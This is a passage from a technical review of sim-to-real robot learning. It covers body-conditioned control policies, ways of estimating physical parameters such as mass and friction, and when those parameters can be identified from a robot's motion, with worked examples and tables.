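The 2018 vector also allows at most seven joints and assumes that every joint is revolute, meaning that it rotates like an elbow, so it cannot represent a prismatic joint, which slides. Its fixed slots are ambiguous, because the last wrist joint falls in slot five on one arm and slot seven on another, and a zero can mean either a joint at angle zero or no joint.

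Some recent systems keep the slots but assign joints to them more consistently. *CROSSBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) uses 33 named joint slots for humanoid robots, with a flag that marks the joints a robot lacks. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the padding at the start instead of the end, so that the gripper always occupies the last slots. Its policy for robot arms has 12 slots and allows both revolute and sliding joints.

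Other policies drop fixed slots and give each joint its own description. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, use an architecture called URMA that works this way. Let d_j be the fixed description of joint j, such as its axis and torque limit, and o_j its current readings, such as angle and speed. One network f turns the description into a list of positive weights that add up to 1, and a second network g encodes the readings:

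w_j = softmax(f(d_j)/τ),  h = Σ_j w_j ⊙ g(o_j),

where τ is a learned constant that controls how concentrated the weights are. The weights determine which entries of h a joint contributes to, so the network in effect learns its own slots, and joints with similar descriptions share them. Since h is a sum over joints, it has the same length for a robot with 12 joints or 30, and the order of the joints makes no difference.

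The output needs similar treatment. In Bohlinger and Peters (2025), *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, the main network turns h and the whole-body readings into a list u, and the average command for joint j is the dot product w_j · u. This policy, trained on 50 legged robots at once, reached a higher level of difficulty than the original URMA. Both clearly outperformed a policy that padded its inputs with zeros and one with a separate output layer for each robot.

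Bohlinger and Peters also changed how training varies the body. Training now scales body parts, masses, joint friction, damping, motor limits and other properties, and puts the new values in the joint descriptions. It then perturbs the body's actual values again without updating the descriptions, so the policy learns to use a description that is always slightly wrong, as it would be on hardware.

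A graph can also represent how the robot's parts connect. *DexGrasp-Zero* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents a robot hand as a graph whose nodes are anatomical units such as fingertips and knuckles. Each node contains joint limits, speed limits, damping, axis directions and the offset from its parent, all taken from the URDF file. The policy outputs a bend, a spread and a twist for each node, and a fixed table converts these into commands for the hand's motors.

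Their ablations suggest that this shared set of movements matters more than the physical numbers. They trained on four simulated hands and tested on two others. The full policy grasped successfully 85% of the time. Success fell to 80.5% without the physical description, and to 34% when raw joint commands replaced the bend, spread and twist. It fell to 63% when they removed both the list of movements each joint can make and the penalty for attempting impossible ones.

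### How many bodies does training need?

Ai and colleagues generated 1,012 simulated robots, including humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots, with different link sizes, joint limits and numbers of knees. They held out a fifth of them and trained policies on between 5% and 100% of the rest. Within a class, training on all the remaining robots instead of 5% could double the reward on unseen robots. Performance levelled off at around 100 training bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots but kept improving for humanoids. Collecting more data from the 5% sample helped little beyond a fourfold increase, so the gain came from more varied bodies rather than more data.

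They trained an expert policy for every robot, then trained one network to copy them all, which is similar to a method that failed for Yu and colleagues. It may have worked here because all the experts shared a reward that favoured stable and natural walking, which would have kept their gaits similar. Training the experts alone took five days on 160 GPUs. Bohlinger and Peters trained a single policy directly by reinforcement learning in about 40 hours on one GPU, although they used only 50 base robots.

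Fan and colleagues found no such early plateau for robot arms. They generated a million arms, of which about 800,000 produced a usable demonstration. The full policy succeeded 63.0% of the time on unseen simulated arms. Training on half the arms lowered the success rate by 6.5 percentage points, and training on an eighth, still about 100,000 arms, lowered it by 26.8. The arms differed in far more ways than the legged robots did, and the policy had to use camera images to find and handle objects, which may explain why it needed so many arms.

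The benefit of training on more robots also depends on the method. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025), return on unseen simulated bodies rose as the training set grew from 25 to 100 robots. On sloping ground, it rose faster for a policy with memory than for the baseline.

A large set of bodies may still not vary in every parameter. Ai and colleagues held joint damping, mass distribution and motor type fixed within each class, so their policy could learn little about how those quantities should change its behaviour.

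### Results on unseen real robots

Four of these studies ran their policies on real robots that had not been in the training set, without any further training.

| Study | What the description contains | Unseen real robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | Properties of each joint and its motor | Go2 (four legs) | Walked on grass, gravel and cobblestones |
| | | H1 (humanoid) | Walked on a flat floor, less well than the Go2 |
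| Bohlinger and Peters | The same kind, varied much more widely | Go2 and Silver Badger (four legs) | Walked well, even when pushed |
| | | Booster T1 (humanoid) | Walked forward and sideways, often fell when turning or backing up |
| | | H1 (humanoid) | Too unstable to transfer |
| Wu and colleagues | Limits, damping and geometry of a hand | LEAP, Inspire and Revo2 hands | 82% of grasps, against 75% without the description |
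| Fan and colleagues | Position, axis and type of each joint | Franka arm | 14 of 20 trials, against 11 without the description |
| | | OpenYAM arm | 13 of 20 trials, against 0 without the description |

Four-legged robots transferred best. The Silver Badger is the hardest of these because it has a spine joint, which no training robot had. Humanoids are less stable. The two H1 results may differ because Ai and colleagues trained on hundreds of generated humanoids, some with a structure like the H1's, whereas Bohlinger and Peters started from 23 humanoid models. Bohlinger and Peters' policy did control the H1 once they included it in training.

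The two walking studies did not run a policy without the description on hardware, so we can't tell how much of their success came from it. The other two studies did. For the hands, the difference was about ten grasps out of 150, which could be chance, although it was in the same direction for all three hands and in simulation. The OpenYAM result is much clearer. In simulation, leaving out the description reduced performance by only 5.1 points, probably because the camera images show much of the arm's shape. But the OpenYAM has a shorter reach than about 99% of the training arms, and on it the version without the description failed every time. Fan and colleagues conclude that varied training prepares a policy for bodies like those in the training set, while the description helps most for bodies at the edge of it. That conclusion rests on one arm and one task, but a model trained on that same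 type of arm succeeded only 7 times out of 20.

*OmniAct* still describes the robot's body only by its geometry. Stiffness, damping and mass varied widely among the generated arms, but the policy does not receive them. Chen and colleagues made the same division between geometry and dynamics in 2018.

Some policies leave the body out of the input. *H-Zero* (2025) gives body descriptions only to the critic during training, and its humanoid policies did better on unseen robots when the training set was broader. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) describes an arm policy that receives only the positions of objects relative to the end effector, with no joint angles or robot-specific features. It averaged an 80.2% success rate across five simulated arms, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier method.

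A policy of this kind leaves the joint movements to the arm's own controller. This works well as long as every arm can move its gripper along the same path, but arms near the limit of their reach often can't. When Fan and colleagues placed an object at the edge of a small Lite6 arm's reach, their policy grasped it from the side, with the gripper almost flat against the table. On the OpenYAM, which could reach that spot easily, the same policy picked the object up from above.

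## Where do the parameter values come from when the policy is used?

A conditioned policy needs a value for ξ when it runs on a real robot. Engineers can measure the parameters, take them from design files, fit them to recorded motion, or try different inputs on the robot and keep whichever works best. They can also train a second network to estimate the parameters while the policy runs.

| Source of ξ | Real data needed | Main cost | If the system changes |
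|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement or design file | None, or bench tests | Skilled labour | Measure again |
| Offline fit | Seconds to minutes of recorded motion | Many simulator runs | Record and fit again |
| Reward search | Tens to hundreds of attempts at the task | Time on the robot, and falls | Search again |
| Online estimation | None before use | Extra training in simulation | The estimate can follow |

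### Measurements and design files

A robot's design files contain many of the parameter values. *Integrated Identification of Collaborative Robots for Robot Assisted 3D Printing Processes* (2026) starts from 3D models of the parts. Design software computes each part's volume, and multiplying that by the robot's average density (its total mass divided by its total volume) gives the part's mass. For a six-joint arm, this yields 39 geometric parameters and initial estimates of 60 inertial parameters, ten for each moving link.

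Assuming an average density is unreliable for a link with a heavy motor at one end, because the link's density is not uniform. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Biped Locomotion*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) found that the manufacturer's model of their small humanoid was reasonably accurate for every part except the torso, which holds the computer and five motors.

Measuring a part can be harder than it sounds. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) describes a test of a robot's leg in which the researchers disconnected the knee drive, let a leg segment swing freely, and timed ten swings. If the segment has mass m, its centre of mass is a distance r from the pivot, and it swings f times a second, its inertia about the pivot and then about its own centre of mass are

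I_P = mrg / (2πf)²,  I_CoM = I_P − mr².

Suppose m = 2 kg, r = 15 cm and f = 1.2 Hz. Then I_P is about 0.052 kg·m² and I_CoM is about 0.0067 kg·m². The reported uncertainty in r is 1 cm. If we measure r as 16 cm instead, I_CoM is 0.0040 kg·m², which is 40% lower, because the last step subtracts mr² from I_P and the two are nearly equal.

Joint friction has to be measured on the assembled robot. Bargellini, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Sim2Real Transfer for Torque-Controlled Robots through Real2Sim Dynamics Estimation*, slowly raised the torque on each joint of a seven-joint Franka arm until the joint moved. The torque required ranged from 0.23 to 0.88 N·m. One joint needed 0.44 N·m in one direction and 0.67 N·m in the other, so a single friction value would have been wrong for that joint.

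These methods suit parameters of the robot's own body, but they don't help much with the floor it will walk on next or an object it has not yet picked up.

### Fitting the simulator to recorded motion

An offline fit works backwards from motion. Engineers record the robot's states and actions, run the same actions in the simulator with a candidate ξ, and measure how far the simulated motion departs from the recording. An optimiser then adjusts ξ to shrink the difference. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) states the objective as

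ξ̂ = argmin_ξ Σ_t ‖ f(s_t, a_t; ξ) − s_{t+1} ‖²,

where f is one step of the simulator.

Suppose the block from earlier accelerates at 2 m/s² under a 10 N push and at 7 m/s² under a 20 N push. Only m = 2 kg and μ = 0.3 fit both measurements. The first measurement alone would also fit m = 2.5 kg and μ = 0.2, so the estimates depend on which motions the engineers recorded.

They therefore usually choose the commands carefully. *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes sending each motor sudden steps, slow ramps and oscillations of rising frequency, then searching for the stiffness, damping and friction that best reproduce the recorded joint angles. Many studies search with CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, tests them all, and shifts the distribution towards the ones that did best.

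*REALM* (2025) fits the friction and armature of each joint in a seven-joint arm, 14 numbers in total. Armature is the extra inertia a joint has because its motor must also spin up its own rotor. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also fits the motor delay. Fitting all three on a UR7e arm cut the error in simulated joint angles from about 7° to under 2°. The researchers first had to run the same low-level controller in simulation and on the arm, because otherwise the fitted friction values would have included the effects of a software difference.

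A simulator that matches recordings better does not guarantee a better policy, so the more useful studies also test what happens on the robot.

**Differentiable simulation.** Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, used a simulator that calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the simulated motion, so the optimiser can follow this gradient instead of testing batches of candidate values. They attached a metal bar to a single motor, recorded 40-second runs of varied motion, and fitted the motor's armature and the two gains of its controller.

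On a separate 10-second run, the fitted model's average position error was 8.7 milliradians, or half a degree, compared with 14.2 milliradians for a model built from test-stand measurements. The comparison favors the fitted model because the stand recorded only steady speeds, and the researchers had to limit the load after high braking torques repeatedly broke the shaft.

With so few parameters, the gradient made no difference, and an evolutionary search reached the same error in the same time, about a minute and a half. The gradient becomes useful with many parameters. Kovalev and colleagues also replaced the motor controller's equations with a small neural network and fitted its 1,217 weights, which lowered the error to 7.5.

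**Matching distributions.** Replaying actions in simulation works poorly for walking robots, because a tiny difference at one footfall soon puts the simulated robot somewhere else. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, therefore ignored the order of the readings. For each joint, they sorted the real and simulated values of position, speed and policy action separately, then averaged the differences between matching entries. If the real joint passes through 10°, 20° and 30° while the simulated one passes through 20°, 30° and 10°, a moment-by-moment comparison gives errors of 10°, 10° and 20°, but the error after sorting is zero. They needed no cameras to track the robot's body.

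The first test fitted six friction and armature values to noisy recordings in simulation, where the true values were known. At the highest noise level, the method's average error was 19%, versus 86% for comparing the same kinds of readings moment by moment.

For the real four-legged robot, they fitted a small network for each joint instead of ξ. Each network adds a correction to the motor's torque. They had found in simulation that when a spring pulled on one leg, adjusting friction and armature produced policies far worse than the original, because no values of those parameters could imitate a spring.

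**Torque-controlled arms.** Most learned policies output target positions, and a separate controller turns these into torques and corrects some of the simulator's errors. A policy that outputs torques directly lacks this correction. Bargellini and colleagues fitted a model of their arm using a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in each generation and alters them at random to make the next. It adjusted 21 friction coefficients and the inertias of the seven links. In the published tables, all the inertia values within each link changed by nearly the same factor, ranging from 0.73 to 1.37 across links, so the algorithm seems to have adjusted far fewer independent values than the number of parameters suggests. They corrected the gravity torques by hand.

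They then trained a policy with friction varying by 10% and inertia by 5% around the fitted values. Wider variation made training unstable.

| Study | What the fit adjusts | Real data | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovalev and colleagues, small legged robot | Armature, friction, damping | Recorded joint motion | Walked 1.64 m in 7 s instead of 1.12 m, and veered 27° instead of 109° |
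| Dao and Fern, spring tied to one leg | Torque correction for one joint | 64 walks of 4 s | Told to walk 4 m forward, stopped 0.18 m short instead of 2 m |
| Dao and Fern, walking on hind legs | Torque correction for each joint | 64 walks of 4 s | When walking sideways to one side, drifted 0.2 m forward instead of 1.2 m |
| Bargellini and colleagues, Franka arm | Friction and inertia | Recorded joint motion | Got close to its targets; the paper gives plots but no figure for the gain |

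The gains are large for a few minutes of data, but the comparisons favour the fitted simulators. Kovalev and colleagues compared their fitted simulator with one left at its default settings, and used no domain randomisation for either policy. A randomised policy would have been a stronger baseline. Dao and Fern trained their original policy with randomisation, which makes their result more convincing, although performance on one of the hind-leg turning commands was slightly worse after the fit.

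Dao and Fern also report that their humanoid, Digit, fell over whenever it tried to walk backward. The recordings therefore contained no backward walking, and the fit could not reproduce the fault. A fit of this kind can improve a policy that already partly works, but it has little data to use if the robot falls at once.

These three studies trained or retrained a policy in the fitted simulator. An engineer with a conditioned policy could skip that step and enter the fitted ξ as its input. The results above show that better parameters make a better training simulator, but this is only indirect evidence that entering them into an existing policy would work as well. A torque-correcting network also can't be entered as a short list of numbers.

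Fitted values may not be physically correct either. In *Follow the Gradient*, Collins, Brown and colleagues (2021) fitted 71 parameters of an arm to 0.2 seconds of motion. When they kept masses, inertias and gravity within 20% of their nominal values, the error was 131. Without limits it was 2.7, but the links became heavier and the simulated arm sagged under its own weight in a longer run. Fitting to a different 0.2 seconds of motion gave different parameters.

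Part of the mismatch may lie in the simulator's equations. *PaletteSim* (2026) describes a neural simulator that can imitate several physics engines, with a learned code that controls its behaviour. The researchers fitted it to 1.6 seconds from each of 40 clips of a humanoid robot and tested its predictions of the next half second. Fitting the code along with the physical parameters cut the prediction error by a further 20% compared with choosing the best of a few fixed codes.

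### Searching for the input that earns the most reward

Nobody needs the true ξ if some other value makes the robot perform well. Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, trained a conditioned policy in the usual way, then searched for the input that earned the most reward in the target environment:

ξ* = argmax_ξ J_target(π(a | s, ξ)).

The policy's weights stay fixed while CMA-ES draws a batch of candidate values for ξ, eight if ξ has five entries. The policy runs three episodes with each candidate, and CMA-ES uses the average rewards to choose where to draw the next batch. The only measurement needed is a score for each episode, which can be as simple as the distance covered before a fall.

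Suppose the motor pushing the earlier 2 kg block with μ = 0.3 delivers only 80% of the force the policy commands. Given the true ξ, the policy commands 10 N and the block gets 8 N, so it accelerates at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². The search would find that m = 2.5 kg works better, because the policy then commands 12.5 N and the block gets the 10 N it needs. Keeping m at 2 kg and raising μ to 0.425 works just as well. Both inputs describe the block incorrectly but compensate for a weak motor that the parameter list doesn't include.

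Yu, Liu and Turk tested this by training policies in one simulator, DART, and running them in another, MuJoCo, which handles contact between bodies differently. In some tests they also added a delay that training had not included. They gave every competing method further training in the target environment, with the same number of steps as the search used.

On the hopper, the search succeeded when training had varied five or ten parameters, while the competing methods failed. No method succeeded when training had varied only two. The researchers suggest that two parameters produced too little variety in behaviour for the search to choose from. Varying more parameters can therefore help here, even if nobody could measure their values. The search also worked for a four-legged robot whose motors behaved differently from those in training, while under a robust policy the robot sank towards the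 ground.

The search did not always have an advantage. A robust policy did about as well as the search on a two-legged runner, and online estimation did about as well on a simulated cheetah.

The difficulty is the number of trials. The largest budget in these tests, 50,000 steps, amounted to between 100 and 300 episodes, which would be a lot of falls for a real walking robot. In 2019, Yu and colleagues brought the number down to 25 on the Darwin OP2, a humanoid that costs less than $10,000. They did this in three stages:

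1. They recorded the robot moving its joints in the air, standing up and falling over. They then fitted the simulator to many random subsets of these recordings. The spread of the fitted values, plus a 10% margin on each side, gave a training range for each of 14 parameters.
2. They trained a conditioned policy over those ranges, with a small network that compressed the 14 parameters into a latent code of three numbers before they reached the policy. Searching over three numbers takes far fewer trials than searching over 14.
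3. They ran the policy on the real robot with five random codes, then with 20 more that a Bayesian optimiser chose using the results so far. The score was the distance walked before the robot lost its balance. The whole search took less than 15 minutes.

The researchers compared the searched policy with a policy trained on the single best-fitting simulator and with a robust policy trained on the same ranges. In five runs of each, only the searched policy walked the 0.8 m to the edge of the board. It took larger steps than the robust policy, and its results varied more from run to run. The comparison is a little uneven because the other two policies got no practice on the real robot. The researchers argue that fewer than 2,500 steps of data would not have improved them much, but did not test this.

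A search produces one fixed value for one task. If the robot moves to a different floor or picks up a load, that value may no longer be good, and finding a new one takes another round of trials.

### Estimating the parameters while the policy runs

Online estimation aims to keep up with such changes. In the 2017 method, Yu and colleagues trained a second network, φ, to estimate ξ from the last three steps of motion:

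ξ̂_t = φ(s_{t−3}, a_{t−3}, s_{t−2}, a_{t−2}, s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, s_t).

At each step the estimator computes ξ̂ from the history, the policy chooses an action from the current state and ξ̂, and the new state and action replace the oldest ones in the history. Yu and colleagues chose a history of three steps as the minimum for learning dynamics in which forces determine accelerations.

Training the estimator doesn't require reinforcement learning. The simulator's true ξ is available, so every stretch of simulated motion comes with the right answer, and the network learns by minimising the squared error

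Σ_i ‖ φ(H_i) − ξ_i ‖²,

where H_i is a three-step history and ξ_i is the value the simulator was using. Covering every possible motion would take far too much data. Yu and colleagues therefore collected only motion that the policy would produce when doing its task. They drew values of ξ, ran the trained policy with the correct ξ as input, and cut the resulting motion into short histories.

#### Why the first version failed

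The policy performed much worse with this estimator than with the true ξ. The estimator had been trained only on motion from a policy that received the correct value. In use, its first estimate was bound to be slightly wrong. The policy then acted on the wrong value and produced motion unlike anything in the training data, which made the next estimate worse.

For example, a policy given the true mass pushes the 2 kg block with 10 N and the 4 kg block with 20 N, and both accelerate at 2 m/s². With force F and acceleration a, the mass in this data always equals both F/5 and F/(a + 3). The second formula is the correct physics for μ = 0.3, but the network could just as well learn the first, which ignores how the block responds.

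Suppose the real block weighs 2 kg and the first estimate is 4 kg. The policy pushes with 20 N, and the block accelerates at 7 m/s². The faulty rule divides 20 by 5 and gives 4 kg again, so the estimate would stay wrong however the block moved.

#### The repair

Yu and colleagues fixed this by adding motion that results from wrong estimates:

1. Draw a true value of ξ and set the simulator to it.
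2. Run the policy, but give it the estimator's current output instead of the true value.
3. Store each three-step history with the true value as its label.
4. Retrain the estimator on the old and new examples together, then return to step 1.

The new data would include an example, labelled 2 kg, in which a 20 N push accelerates a block at 7 m/s². The faulty rule predicts 4 kg for that example, so training to reduce the squared error would move the network towards the rule that uses the acceleration.

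The policy doesn't change during this process. It has already trained on the whole range of ξ, so it can act on whatever value the estimator produces, and the two networks don't have to improve together.

After three to five rounds, the combined system performed nearly as well as the policy given the true ξ. Each round used only 150 seconds of simulated motion, five seconds for each of 30 values of ξ. The method worked for balancing the double pendulum, for an arm throwing a block of unknown mass to a set height, and for a cart swinging up a pole of unknown length with an unknown weight at its tip. In the cart task, the estimator also had to infer velocities, so it estimated four numbers, the most in any of the tests. Yu and colleagues describe estimating long parameter lists as an unsolved problem.

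#### When the floor changes

They tested the estimator's response to sudden change on the hopper. The track had a friction coefficient of 0.9 everywhere except between 20 and 30 metres, where the researchers set it to a range of other values. Three versions of the same policy ran on it:

- One received the true friction at every moment, as if it had a perfect sensor in its foot.
- One received the estimator's output.
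- One received 0.9 throughout, so its input was wrong on the changed stretch.

The version with the estimator did about as well as the one given the true friction, and sometimes better. The version that kept receiving a friction value of 0.9 did worse. In a run where the friction dropped to 0.55, the estimate followed the change, although neither network had trained on friction that varied within an episode. A three-step history helps here because older data from the previous surface can't outweigh the new data.

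The paper again gives only curves, and it tests the estimator in the simulator used for training, so the estimator never received motion that its simulator could not produce. The 2018 study ran the estimator in a different simulator, where it succeeded on the cheetah and failed on the hopper. That study suggests the estimator failed because it matches its input to the most similar simulated experience, which is no longer a good guide when the physics differs.

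Some recent methods still estimate named parameters. *TAM* (2026) describes one, Dynamics as Prompts, which updates the simulator's parameters from the interaction history during use, without changing the network's weights. Li and colleagues' estimator on the Go2 also outputs named quantities, using a longer history of 0.4 seconds. *TAM*'s own module instead encodes the history as a latent code, which it turns directly into corrected motor torques.

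## When can parameters be recovered from motion?

Estimating ξ from motion depends on identifiability, meaning that different values of ξ produce observably different motion. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) defines a system as identifiable from an experiment if no other system would have produced exactly the recorded motion from the recorded starting point and actions. If several systems would have, a fitting program returns one of them, often with no sign that the others exist.

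### One push fits many blocks

Recall that a 10 N push gives 2 m/s² both to the 2 kg block with μ = 0.3 and to a 2.5 kg block with μ = 0.2. Many other blocks would respond in the same way. The push supplies one equation, F = m(a + μg), for two unknowns, so every pair on the curve

m = 10/(2 + 10μ)

fits, from 5 kg on a frictionless table to 1.67 kg at μ = 0.4.

Suppose the estimator picks the wrong pair, (2.5, 0.2). While the target stays at 2 m/s², the conditioned policy still applies the correct force, 2.5 × (2 + 2) = 10 N, and each new push fits the wrong pair as well as the last. If the target rises to 7 m/s², the policy applies 2.5 × (7 + 2) = 22.5 N. The correct force is 20 N, so the block accelerates at 22.5/2 − 3 = 8.25 m/s².

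A second force level separates the pairs, because at 20 N the wrong one predicts 6 m/s² instead of the true 7 m/s². Subtracting one measurement from the other cancels the friction:

m = (F₂ − F₁)/(a₂ − a₁) = (20 − 10)/(7 − 2) = 2 kg,

and μ = 0.3 follows from either push. An online estimator that remembered the first push would therefore correct itself after one bad push at the new target. That is cheap for a block, but one bad step can make a walking robot fall.

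Recovering parameters from motion requires variety in the actions, which control engineers call excitation. Good control tends to remove this variety, because a policy that does a steady task well repeats nearly the same action.

### Measuring what a motion reveals

Two different pushes may still not be enough because measurements are noisy. Suppose pushes of 10 N and 11 N produce accelerations that differ by 0.5 m/s². If the measured difference is 0.4 m/s², the formula gives 2.5 kg and μ = 0.2, the wrong pair again. With pushes of 10 N and 20 N, the same 0.1 m/s² error gives 2.04 kg, close to the true 2 kg.

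Fisher information puts a number on this. For each measurement, take the sensitivities, which are the changes in the predicted motion per unit change in each parameter. For the block's acceleration they are −F/m² for the mass and −g for the friction. Summing their squares and products over all measurements, and leaving out the noise level σ for now, gives

I_mm = Σ F²/m⁴,  I_μμ = Σ g²,  I_mμ = Σ Fg/m².

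I_mm is the information about the mass if the friction were known. When the friction is also unknown, the information left is

S_m = I_mm − I_mμ²/I_μμ,

a quantity called the Schur complement. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, then limits how good any unbiased estimate of the mass can be: its standard error is at least σ/√S_m. The table applies this to the 2 kg block, with accelerations measured to within σ = 0.1 m/s².

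| Two pushes | I_mm | S_m | Smallest standard error in mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N and 10 N | 12.5 | 0 | No limit |
| 10 N and 11 N | 13.8 | 0.03 | 0.57 kg |
| 10 N and 20 N | 31.3 | 3.1 | 0.06 kg |
| No push (coasting) and 20 N | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.03 kg |

A harder push does not always reveal more about the parameters. Coasting is more useful than the 10 N push, although it applies less force, because a coasting block's deceleration depends only on friction. That deceleration gives μ, and the 20 N push then gives the mass.

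### Combinations that no action can separate

Some parameters can't be recovered separately, whatever the robot does. *Learning a System-ID Embedding Space for Domain Specialization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Preiss, Hausman and Sukhatme, 2018) simulates a point mass m driven by a motor with an unknown gain k. A command u produces the acceleration ku/m, so only the ratio k/m can be identified from motion. For example, a full-strength motor (k = 1) with a 2 kg load moves exactly like a motor at 80% strength with a 1.6 kg load.

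For that task, the ratio is also all the policy needs, because the right command depends only on it. The two systems' ratios become different if something changes the mass alone. For example, adding a known 1 kg weight to each gives ratios of 0.33 and 0.31.

Decades of work on robot arms have established that only certain linear combinations of the links' inertial parameters are identifiable. *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026) points out that these combinations follow from how the joints are arranged, so a better estimator cannot separate the individual parameters. A least-squares fit that tries to separate them can return physically impossible values, such as a negative mass. *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* (2026) describes two remedies. One adds constraints so that the fitted values correspond to a physically possible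 distribution of mass, and the other rewrites the parameters so that impossible values cannot occur. With either remedy, several physically possible sets of values may still fit the data.

Entanglement also causes a problem for estimator networks trained by squared error, because they output the average of the values that fit. Suppose a 10 N push has produced 2 m/s², and the two ends of the earlier curve, (5 kg, 0) and (1.67 kg, 0.4), are equally likely. Their average is (3.33 kg, 0.2), which isn't on the curve. A policy given this average would apply 13.3 N to produce 2 m/s², when either block needs only 10 N. Averaging does no harm when the entangled parameters are motor gain and mass, because the pairs that fit lie on a straight line through zero, so their average has the same ratio.

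### What one experiment leaves open

Ulusarslan and colleagues worked out exactly what remains unknown about the matrices A and B in a linear system ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the state and u is the input. They use the starting state and the inputs to define a "visible subspace", the set of directions in which the experiment can move the system. A joint lies outside it if the joint starts at rest and no motor moves it, directly or through other joints.

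An informative experiment provably determines the dynamics inside the visible subspace uniquely and leaves the dynamics outside it completely undetermined. In simulated systems with ten state variables and no measurement noise, three of four standard fitting methods recovered the visible part almost exactly but got the whole system wrong. Identifiability also depended strongly on the starting state. Among systems that the inputs could not fully reach, 27% were identifiable when about a quarter of the starting values were non-zero, and all were identifiable when every starting value was non-zero.

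The input also has to vary enough. An input is persistently exciting of order r if no fixed weighted sum of the input and its first r − 1 derivatives is zero throughout the experiment. A constant push has a zero derivative, so it reaches only order one. A single sine wave reaches order two, because its second derivative is a multiple of the wave itself. The experiment is informative if the input's order is at least one higher than the dimension of the visible subspace. These results assume linear dynamics and exact measurements of the whole state, so there is no reason to expect recovery to be easier on a robot with friction, contacts and noisy sensors.

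Mendez, Schena and colleagues (2026) give a more complex example in *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification*. They simulated air flowing past three devices that extract energy from it, a simplified stand-in for turbines in a wind farm, and fitted a simpler six-parameter model, the "digital twin", to noisy readings from the simulation.

The first 50 episodes sent a constant command to all three devices. Four of the six parameters describe how the flow responds to an oscillating command, so they had no effect on the readings when the command was constant. Among the fits whose error was within 5% of the best, one of these parameters ranged from 4.80 to 7.05, yet the predicted flow speed changed by at most 3%. More episodes with the same command would not have helped recover these four parameters.

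Mendez and colleagues then ran 52 episodes in which the commands oscillated at several frequencies, and fitted a new twin to them. Two of the four parameters came out close to their true values (0.399 against 0.40, and 0.111 against 0.10). The other two did not, and one reached the upper limit of its allowed range. They attribute this partly to a mechanism that the twin lacks, for which the other parameters compensate. On the oscillating commands, the twin fitted to constant commands had an error of 18.6, almost five times that of the new twin, although the two were about equally accurate on constant commands. A good fit to routine operation is therefore weak evidence that a twin will be accurate when the system is run differently.

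The varied commands also performed better here, with a return of 66 compared with 39 for the constant command, although the constant command was a poor one.

### How error grows with the number of parameters

Yu and colleagues' 2017 estimator predicted at most four parameters. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt it for a simulated hopper and tested it with more. The mean squared error of its estimates was about 10⁻⁵ with two varying parameters and about 10⁻² with eight (the masses of four body parts, the damping of three joints and the friction of the ground). The root-mean-square error therefore grew about thirtyfold.

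A longer list of parameters plausibly hurts because each added parameter can compensate for errors in the others, while the history the network receives stays the same length. The test doesn't isolate this cause, though. Zhou and colleagues don't say which two parameters they varied in the easy case, and they kept the small network from the 2017 paper, which may have been too small for eight parameters.

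Even two parameters can be too many to recover from motion. In Zhou and colleagues' other task, a robot arm has to strike a ball so that it stops at a target, and the ball's mass and damping vary. Until the arm touches the ball, its motion contains no information about either, and by then the strike is under way. The policy that acted on estimates left the ball 1.11 m from the target on average, compared with 0.30 m for a robust policy and 0.13 m with the true values as input. Zhou and colleagues concluded that motion from doing the task may not reveal the parameters, so they trained a separate policy to probe the environment beforehand.

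The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how accurately they can be recovered. In the simulations of *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, the best estimates of 68 parameters of a humanoid were off by 1.3% of the search range on average, while the best estimates of 50 parameters of a four-legged robot were off by 7.3%. The two sets covered different quantities, and only the four-legged robot's included joint friction, which was the hardest group to estimate.

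### Designing motions that separate parameters

Engineers can choose the motions for an identification experiment by computing the Fisher information in advance. This is a matrix, which can be reduced to a single score in several ways. A-optimal design minimises the sum of the error bounds over all parameters, while E-optimal design improves the estimate of the combination of parameters about which the data are least informative. Blanke and Lelarge (2022), in *Online greedy identification of linear dynamical systems*, chose each input to gain the most information at the next step. In short experiments on linear systems, this rule did as well as more elaborate planning, and sometimes better.

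The computation requires the parameters that the experiment is meant to estimate, so researchers use an initial guess or update the guess during the experiment.

The researchers behind the 2026 trajectory-design method object to A-optimal design because vigorous motion can improve its score without separating the parameters. Their example is a mass with damping. Under a sustained push, a heavier mass with less damping moves almost identically. If θ is the response to the push and φ the damping, an error in the estimate of φ leaks into θ as

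error in θ = error in φ × (Σ u·ẋ)/(Σ u²),

where u is the push and ẋ the speed. A push that always points along the motion makes the leak large. Alternating between strong and weak pushes keeps the top sum small. In their test, both kinds of push led to a nearly perfect fit to the recorded motion, but only the alternating one recovered the true parameters and predicted new motion well.

For robots with dozens of parameters, they automate the choice:

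1. Take a walking or flying policy that already works and keep it fixed. Only its commands, such as speed and direction, will change.
2. Propose a 10-second sequence of commands, divided into five segments, and run it in simulation.
3. Change each parameter slightly, run the sequence again, and compute how much of that parameter's effect no other parameter can imitate. Scale the result so that vigorous motion alone earns little.
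4. Score each parameter by its best segment and add the logarithms of the scores. A parameter that no segment reveals then lowers the total sharply.
5. Improve the sequence with CMA-ES, run the winner on the robot, and fit the parameters to the recording.

The table gives the average error in simulation, as a percentage of each parameter's search range.

| Robot | Parameters | New method | A-optimal method | Ordinary commands |
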